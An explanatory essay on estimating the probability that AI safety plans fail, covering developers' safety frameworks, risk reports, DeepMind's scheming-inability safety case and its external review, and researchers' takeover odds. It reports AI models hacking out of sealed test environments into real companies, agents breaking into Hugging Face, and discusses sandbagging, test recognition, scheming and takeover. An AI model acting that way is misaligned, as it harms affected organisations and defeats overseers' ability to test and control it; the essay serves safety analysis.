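# How AI safety planners can account for the chance that their own plans fail

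## Plans for AI safety and the ways they can fail

A safety plan is a published account of how a company, research group or government means to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Planners sometimes admit that they have no plan for the hardest part of the problem. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence. Singh explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that people may no longer be able to judge whether a superintelligent system's reasoning and actions are safe.

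### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

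A roadmap is a list of safety goals with dates. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, for instance, sets a target date of 1 July 2027 for broadly hardening the company's systems against theft of its models and tampering with their training.

A research agenda is a programme of research on a stated safety problem. For example, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Anthropic's work on having AI agents carry out the training that corrects a model's alignment failures.

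Developers and researchers make different commitments in these documents. In a framework, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. In a roadmap, it promises work by a date, though Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, describes roadmap goals as public goals and "not hard commitments". Researchers who publish an agenda can promise only effort, because they can't guarantee a discovery. Anthropic's policy also recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause particular catastrophes. A safety case is a structured argument of this sort, with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

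### Four ways to fail

Evaluators of public programmes use terms for failure that also apply to AI safety. Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *Purposeful Program Theory*, give the example of a scheme that provides every participant with seven apples a week to improve their health. Collins, in *Program theory*, describes one way the scheme might work: the apples are delivered, people eat them, their vitamin C levels rise, and their health improves. If health does not improve, the evaluator looks for the step that failed.

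A plan can fail because people don't carry it out. The apples may never be delivered, which Funnell and Rogers call implementation failure, or they may be delivered but not eaten. Anthropic's roadmap provides a partial example from AI. One goal was to prototype the company's main work under extreme security, including computers cut off from outside networks. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes but had not focused on the matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work". The company still judged that it had broadly achieved the goal, and it may be right about the substance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. An unkept commitment can lead outsiders to count on protection that doesn't exist.

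A plan can also fail after everyone has done their part, which Funnell and Rogers call theory failure. For example, people may eat the apples but their vitamin C does not rise, or it rises and they fall ill anyway. AI developers test dangerous capabilities in sealed computing environments, on the theory that the seal keeps any harm inside. But Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that models from several developers had hacked their way out of such environments and into real companies. Nolan (2026) reported his statement in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

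People can disagree about whether an incident is an implementation failure or a theory failure, and the two need different remedies. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that break-ins by its Claude models resulted from misconfigured tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then later walked the letter back. Careful set-up would be enough if misconfiguration was the only cause, but it would not correct the models' goals if those were also at fault.

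Telling the two apart requires measuring the intermediate steps. An evaluator who never measured vitamin C can't tell which step failed, and some AI results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic ran an extra check on a representative sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. The existing reviews may catch everything, or both checks may miss the same problem because of what engineers call a common cause of failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. A clean result alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but planting faults in the data would help.

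A safety plan can also fail by being finished too late, even if it is sound in every other respect. Anthropic's dates show how this could happen. The company thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers, but the target date for its main security goal is July 2027. It also postponed the first phase of its extreme-security project from May to September 2026 to free resources for that goal. However, Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards ahead of a January 2027 target.

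*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes a more severe version of the timing problem. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. Anthropic has not published a strategy in those terms. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, in which case a research programme that needs six months would fail even if every idea in it were correct.

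Finally, the estimate of the plan's chances may itself be wrong. A traveller who misreads the timetable may feel certain of catching a train that has already left. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give this problem a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

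where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. A risk report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that it puts the risk at one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The true figure is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

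Ord and colleagues point out that correcting for possible flaws in an argument hardly changes a moderate probability, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. But that holds only when flawed arguments are rare. Suppose a planner puts the chance of failure at 10%, but the reasoning has a 30% chance of being unsound, and the plan would fail half the time if it were. The chance of failure is then 22% (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but the chance that an argument about untested methods for future AI systems is flawed is probably closer to 30% than to one in a thousand.

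OpenAI made an error of this kind in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety assumptions had not been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The safeguards failed, and the company had also trusted them too much.

### What a quoted chance of success covers

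A quoted "chance of success" often accounts for only one of these four failures, typically that the method doesn't work. Suppose a researcher gives a method an 80% chance of working if developers apply it properly and in time. If there is a 75% chance that they apply it properly, and a 75% chance that they then finish in time, the plan succeeds in 45% of cases (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75). This doesn't allow for errors in the three estimates. Quoted odds may also be for something other than the plan's success. Many of the odds that AI researchers quote are for AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. A plan can miss all its goals without a takeover happening, and the world can avoid a takeover for reasons unrelated to the plan.

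Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about eighty of them occur. The outcome of a single plan is very little evidence about calibration, because a plan with an 80% chance of success still fails one time in five.

A planner can estimate the probability of an outcome in two broad ways. On the inside view, the planner predicts from the details of the plan: the tasks, the staff and the known obstacles. On the outside view, the planner sets those details aside and looks at how similar plans turned out. The set of similar past cases is the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is the base rate. The outside view helps counter the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own plan will go better or finish sooner than similar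 plans have.

The outside view also requires judgment. For Anthropic's security goal for July 2027, the natural reference class is the company's earlier roadmap goals, and the base rate is the share that it met on time. But the first phase of the extreme-security project was "broadly achieved" after its deadline had moved by four and a half months. The company also retired its alignment goal "in its current form", having done some of the work less extensively than it had intended. Because the class holds only a handful of goals, the base rate changes a good deal depending on whether these count as successes.

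### What the probability is for

The probability that a plan will fail matters because it affects what the planner does next, starting with whether to proceed. Any estimate will be rough, and some people see that as a reason to ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had raised the alarm also lacked large statistical trials to support their warnings. Risk managers regularly use imprecise and contested expert judgments, and they have no alternative when they must choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

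A related worry is that giving weight to small probabilities of enormous harm might rule out almost everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are very far from tiny. This answers the worry about tiny probabilities but doesn't establish whether the claimed ones are sound.

Whether to proceed also depends on what would happen otherwise. Anthropic says that if it reaches highly capable AI with a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only for as long as it believes the lead is significant, because the world may end up less safe if one developer stops and less careful ones carry on. The same 20% chance of failure could be a reason to stop in one situation and to continue in another, so planners need to estimate the risk of each option, including a pause.

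How much to spend on a fallback, which is what the planner will do if the main plan fails, also depends on the probability of that failure. Other things equal, a fallback is worth ten times as much when the main plan has a 50% chance of failing as when it has a 5% chance, because the planner is ten times as likely to need it. A rough estimate is often good enough for this purpose, since few budgets would change if the probability were 50% rather than 40%.

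Splitting the total chance of failure by type helps a planner decide what to watch for. A planner who mostly fears that colleagues will drop the work should track staffing and milestones. One who doubts the method needs to test its intermediate steps, as one might test a scurvy remedy by measuring its vitamin C. If the main danger is finishing too late, the planner should watch the pace of AI progress as closely as the plan. A trigger is an observable event that the planner names in advance and that obliges a change of course.

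### Why AI safety is a hard case

Estimates of this kind are most reliable where there are many similar past cases, a known deadline and the chance to learn from failure, and AI safety is short of all three. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and GovAI identifies it as the first company to publish such a policy, so the oldest record covers about three years. Success with today's models is also weak evidence about later ones, which may differ in ways that matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future systems.

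The deadline is a level of capability, so its date can change. A planner has to forecast how fast the safety work will go and how fast the models will improve, and an error in either forecast can make the plan fail. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated back to 2023, while its models were already approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

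Test results may also become less trustworthy as models improve. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep the risk of AI sabotage low, because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Some failures may allow no second attempt. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that its risk be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning too sudden or too lasting to repair afterwards. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the optimists' reply that most predicted disasters, from nuclear power to the Y2K computer bug, were avoided because people fixed problems as they emerged. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, because the break-ins did limited damage and developers paused some training and tightened their safeguards. But people were still able to make repairs in all of these cases, whereas a takeover, which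 by definition lasts, would leave them unable to.

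## What AI developers' own documents say about failure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, but none gives a probability that the safeguards will work or a number for the catastrophic risk the company will accept. The companies state their standards in words instead, and their own executives usually decide whether the standards have been met. Anthropic spreads its account over a policy, a roadmap and a series of risk reports, and it became less sure of parts of that account during 2026.

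### Anthropic's "strong argument" standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, names four levels of AI capability that call for stronger safeguards: helping people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, helping expert teams to make new kinds of such weapons, being capable and trusted enough to commit serious sabotage, and automating research. For each level, the policy recommends a strong argument, which must address a particular harm. For sabotage, the harm is "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", though Anthropic does not say how much higher counts as "substantially".

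Earlier versions of the policy listed the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic stopped doing this for future models because it found the lists too rigid. It acknowledges that the new approach has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two careful analysts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the argument was strong. A numerical limit would show how large the disagreement was, though it would not remove it.

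These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic itself promises less. GovAI points out that at the sabotage level, the company commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. It also expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. In its February 2026 rewrite, it dropped its earlier promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards.

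Anthropic's own experts draft each risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether it is adequate and what to do about it. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would pose much of the risk anyway.

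Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that outsiders couldn't check the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They comment on the report's reasoning and on any claims they dispute, but the policy doesn't require them to give a probability either.

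Anthropic must report any departure from a safeguard it has described and any missed roadmap goal, usually in its next risk report. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over competitors or if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. In the second case, it will delay until it matches them. In other situations, it "would strongly consider" a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls this "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

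Anthropic has nonetheless delayed work that the policy did not require it to delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the first training stage of its next model from November to January to meet higher safety and security standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a setback for the sake of safety. But outsiders could not have predicted this delay from the policy, so they can't use the policy to predict the next one.

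### Stated confidence in the roadmap

Anthropic comes closest to forecasting its own success in the roadmap, whose goals it describes as "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the company's confidence in meeting most of its former goals. In February 2026 the company was "highly confident" that by April it would finish an internal report on data retention and start at least one long-shot security project. It had only "moderate confidence" that it could build a method of attacking its own safeguards that outperformed all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It explained that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict. For tests of alignment, it had high confidence in most of the work and moderate confidence in the part that depends on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

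Anthropic followed good forecasting practice by recording its confidence before it knew the results, separating the parts of a goal that differed in difficulty, and giving reasons. But it did not define terms such as "moderate confidence", which could mean 55% or 80%. Over twenty such goals, Anthropic should expect nine misses at 55% and four at 80%, so a reader who counted the misses still couldn't tell whether it had been overconfident. The roadmap also has no estimate of how likely the company is to achieve all its goals together, or of how much risk would remain if it did.

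Anthropic grades its own results, and some of its goals leave it considerable discretion. Its main security goal is to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. By 15 January 2027, it aims to publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it would miss this goal only if it published neither. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't carry it out. It declines to promise "a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers, who will adapt to its defences.

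Anthropic also defines success and assesses its own progress on its broadest aims. One of these aims appears in its 2026 Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) under the heading "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". The Trust adds a commentary at the end of the report.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the danger that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the August report grades its main claims in words rather than numbers. The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, only the misalignment part has a formal argument.

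One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the training actually used, and tests of the finished models. It rates the problem "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

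Independent pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them could alone, but they add less support if the same error affects several of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, this would weaken the evidence from tests of finished models, and might also weaken the evidence for another of the eight claims, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude may well find errors in the reasoning, but it can't provide independent assurance that Claude models are aligned.

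The overall risk depends heavily on the claim of "very unlikely", because Anthropic rates its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this kind of misalignment does exist. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk from this source is 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4). If the 2% should have been 10%, the remaining risk is 4%. These figures are invented, since Anthropic's wording doesn't specify numbers, but whatever the true values, an error in the first estimate changes the remaining risk by the same proportion.

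ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings in August, though neither went above "low". The rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, after disclosing a previously missed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content. When rating the risk for those months, the company had wrongly assumed that this safeguard was fully in place. A routine check of the filter might have corrected the estimate, which more careful reasoning could not have done.

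Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" when it assessed Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". It was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. A model just good enough to pass every task gets the same score as one far beyond that level. The range of plausible risks has therefore widened, even though the rating is still "low".

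In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold it then used for automated research, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model even though, in its view, the model had not crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, because the company did the extra work without having to settle whether the rule required it. In October it told investors that it relies on lagging indicators, meaning data that arrive after the event, and that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, according to Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026).

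The threshold in the current policy is met when the pace of AI progress doubles and AI itself has plausibly helped to cause the doubling. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, the doubled pace is 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that these statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. However, the rule requiring external review refers to models that cross the threshold, and it is unclear whether a finding about the company as a whole triggers a review.

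In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to thezvi's summary, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. A planner who agrees with METR should keep the estimate low but hold it less firmly, because the report's argument does not adequately support it. The reports have also improved Anthropic's standing with thezvi, a sceptic, who writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed alarming facts it had no duty to disclose.

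### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but it doesn't specify what probability would be low enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must say so publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

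According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. Weaker tests lead to more safeguards when a developer treats such doubt as a reason for caution, but to fewer when it acts only on proof that a model is dangerous.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, with an alert threshold below each. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it builds before the next round of testing will stay under the critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

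The alert system works only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly between tests. DeepMind calls this assumption "approximate continuity" in its April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper also assumes that AI development will continue within the current paradigm, that AI can exceed human ability, that nobody knows when powerful systems will arrive, and that AI research could speed itself up. Stating these assumptions helps planners watch for signs that one has failed. But DeepMind gives no probabilities for them, so readers can't tell which one it thinks is most likely to fail.

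| Document | Probability or accepted risk | Who decides | If a safeguard or goal is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No number; a "strong argument" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic reports it, and must delay in two situations |
| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap | Confidence in words for many goals | Anthropic | Anthropic publishes an update and may change or retire the goal |
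| Anthropic, Risk Report of August 2026 | Ratings such as "low" and "very unlikely" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Numbers for severe harm, none for its probability | Leadership, on internal advice | OpenAI holds back release, or at the highest level development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No number; an adequate safety case | A governance body within the company | DeepMind holds back general release |

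### How a safety case handles doubt

Safety engineers in other industries have long used safety cases, and AI developers are taking them up. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a certain model cannot cause severe harm when employees use it inside the company. The claim has to specify the system, the setting, the harm and the period for which it holds. Smaller claims together imply the top claim, and evidence supports each of them.

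Next, the author and the reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from its support. The author can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies. Any remaining doubt, called residual doubt, is acceptable only if someone has assessed its risk, told the decision-makers and obtained their agreement. A list of limitations at the end of a report doesn't meet this standard, because nobody has said how much each limitation matters.

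The last step is to judge confidence in the top claim. Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, sets a demanding standard called indefeasible confidence, which means that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

A safety case that DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the parts connect. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued in two steps:

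1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps hold, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims are. DeepMind therefore didn't have to prove that the model was aligned, which is much harder.

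The second step still holds if the judgment about one of the two abilities is wrong. Suppose that each judgment of inability has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%, but a common cause, such as a flaw in the testing, could raise that chance to as much as 10%. The first step has no such protection against error. If a model could do severe harm without one of the two abilities, a test showing that it lacked that ability would not rule out severe harm.

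### The external review of DeepMind's case

Six reviewers tested this safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total, with little contact with DeepMind. They read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. Then they checked the logic of each claim, looked for defeaters, weighed the evidence and built three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion. The review is therefore a good source of objections, but not a balanced estimate of how dangerous the model was.

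Some of the problems came from unclear terms in the top claim. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case. In its April 2025 paper, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers therefore had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that employees might give it, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

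The reviewers found the first step of the argument poorly supported. It rests partly on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. Only CrowdStrike is a full counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. One counterexample is enough to refute the premise as worded, though DeepMind may not have meant it to cover accidents.

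The reviewers graded the evidence for the second step on a scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did poorly on the tasks in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that matters, that the model would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model performed as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could make both abilities look weaker than they are, and a shared flaw like this would remove the reserve in the second step.

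DeepMind had named several defeaters itself and held that its case would still stand in the near future. But it did not estimate the remaining risks, explain why they were acceptable, or analyze how much confidence the top claim needed or deserved. The reviewers recommend asking every developer for such an assessment, or at least for a statement of which parts of its case are weakest. They gave no confidence figure of their own because they think confidence means little until the logic is sound and the author has dealt with the defeaters.

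They also recommend that a developer state in advance what behaviour would invalidate its safety case. This matters more in AI than in most industries because a developer that relies on its model lacking situational awareness is also working to increase that awareness, which makes the model more useful.

In fairness to DeepMind, the reviewers judged its case by the standard for a deployment decision, but couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it only as research. DeepMind also deserves credit for publishing the argument and its tests, without which the reviewers couldn't have examined it so closely. They regard the gaps as typical of the field.

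### The EU code and the AI Safety Index

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks for some of what these documents leave out. Developers use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may give the estimate as a number, a range or words such as "unlikely", so Anthropic's style of rating is still allowed.

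Signatories also define in advance the levels of risk they will accept and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and how well the safeguards work. A developer that loses confidence in its tests should therefore widen its margin, even if its best estimate of the risk stays the same. The code does not say how wide the margin should be.

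Anthropic's experience suggests that setting a safety buffer is hard. The first version of its policy required its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in model scale before its models reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic removed the requirement in October 2024, explaining that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions about such buffers. It thought the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" later.

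The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, has a panel of experts grade AI developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The grades are a small panel's judgments of each company's published material and survey answers. They are evidence that informed outsiders find the plans inadequate, but they don't give a probability of failure.

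### Whether developers should state numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wanted proof that developers could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, a level he compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

Developers have serious reasons not to publish such figures. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no record of failures from which to calculate a rate. An exact number can make guesswork look like measurement, and readers may repeat it without the caveats. A fixed limit could also distort the work, since a company that may not exceed 1% has an incentive to find that its risk is 0.9%. The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered scoring the evidence numerically, but decided against reporting point estimates because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Nor would a calculation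 have resolved the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

A verbal rating rests on the same guesswork as a numerical estimate and makes it harder to see. When Anthropic moved misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", its estimate of the risk might have doubled or risen fiftyfold, and decision-makers would respond differently to those two changes. If a company calls events "unlikely" without giving a probability, nobody can check later whether they happened more often than it expected.

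Much of the objection to numbers applies only to single numbers, and a range avoids it. Suppose a developer puts a risk between 0.5% and 2%, and then its best tests stop working. It might keep 1% as its central estimate but widen the range to between 0.1% and 10%. Readers would learn that the developer still thinks the risk is probably low but can no longer rule out a high one. Anthropic said something similar in two sentences in August, but did not say how large the change was.

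Developers also have data on some parts of a plan. Anthropic's automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons that Anthropic reported. If those trials were independent, a perfect record would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons reused eight questions on three generations of filter. Even so, the figure has a known basis, and developers could publish others like it for the parts of a plan they can test repeatedly. For the parts they can't test, such as whether a model would behave the same way with far greater abilities, a wide range and a plain statement of the weakest claim would be more honest than a precise percentage, and more useful than "low".

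## The odds researchers give to particular plans

Individual researchers have been more willing than companies to estimate the chance of failure. Journalists often call these estimates P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and several made headlines in September 2026. Most are of little use to a planner as they stand. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock made predictions checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline. An estimate about a safety plan also needs a stated assumption about what developers and governments do in the meantime. Without one, "a 10% chance of disaster" could be the risk if everyone follows the plan, the risk if nobody does, or an average of the two.

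### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives separate odds for different conditions. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, ordered from the most political will to the least. Political will here means how much governments and company leaders will give up for safety. It largely determines the lead time, which is how long researchers can work on safety before competition forces developers to move faster.

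| Plan | Who backs the safety work | Lead time | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI capabilities grow slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Getting safety research out of the models and preparing a plausibly safe handoff, with limited computing power |
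| E | Almost nobody | None | Trying to increase political will |

A handoff is the point when people leave AI systems to manage the development of the next AI systems, including the safety work. Greenblatt expects the handoff under Plan C might be "janky". That is a serious weakness, because people would probably be too slow to correct the AI systems afterwards.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The difference reflects his view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", as he puts it in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He therefore regards most of the danger as avoidable. But the two plans differ in who is in charge, how long they have and how much they spend. A planner who could get Plan A's ten years but not its investment can't tell from these two figures how much of the reduction in risk would remain.

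The letters describe situations as much as plans. A safety team can't choose Plan A, which needs several governments to agree, and a team stuck in Plan E could do excellent work and still face something like a 75% risk. To get the overall risk, a planner has to weight each situation by how likely it is:

P(takeover) = the sum, over all five plans, of P(plan) × P(takeover | plan)

Whatever the weights, the total must lie between 7% and 75%. Planners can lower it by making a better situation more likely. Every percentage point of probability that moves from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total by 0.68 points. Planners can also reduce the risk within a situation, which lowers the total more when that situation is more likely. If Plan A has a 5% chance of coming about, removing all of its risk would lower the total by only 0.35 points. If Plan C has a 30% chance, cutting its risk by 5 points would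 lower the total by 1.5 points.

Those weights are only illustrative, but similar reasoning can support Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D even though Plan A is much safer. Under Plans C and D, the outcome depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### Christiano's odds for the fastest route

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave his estimates in a personal capacity.

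Christiano gave three public lectures in November 2026, which he and Wiblin published with an introduction. In them, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone, including the US president, would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require deaths.

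Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower because developers won't take the fastest route, but he still considers the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses. He gave no number for the risk with those responses, so his odds, unlike Greenblatt's, don't show how much a good plan would help.

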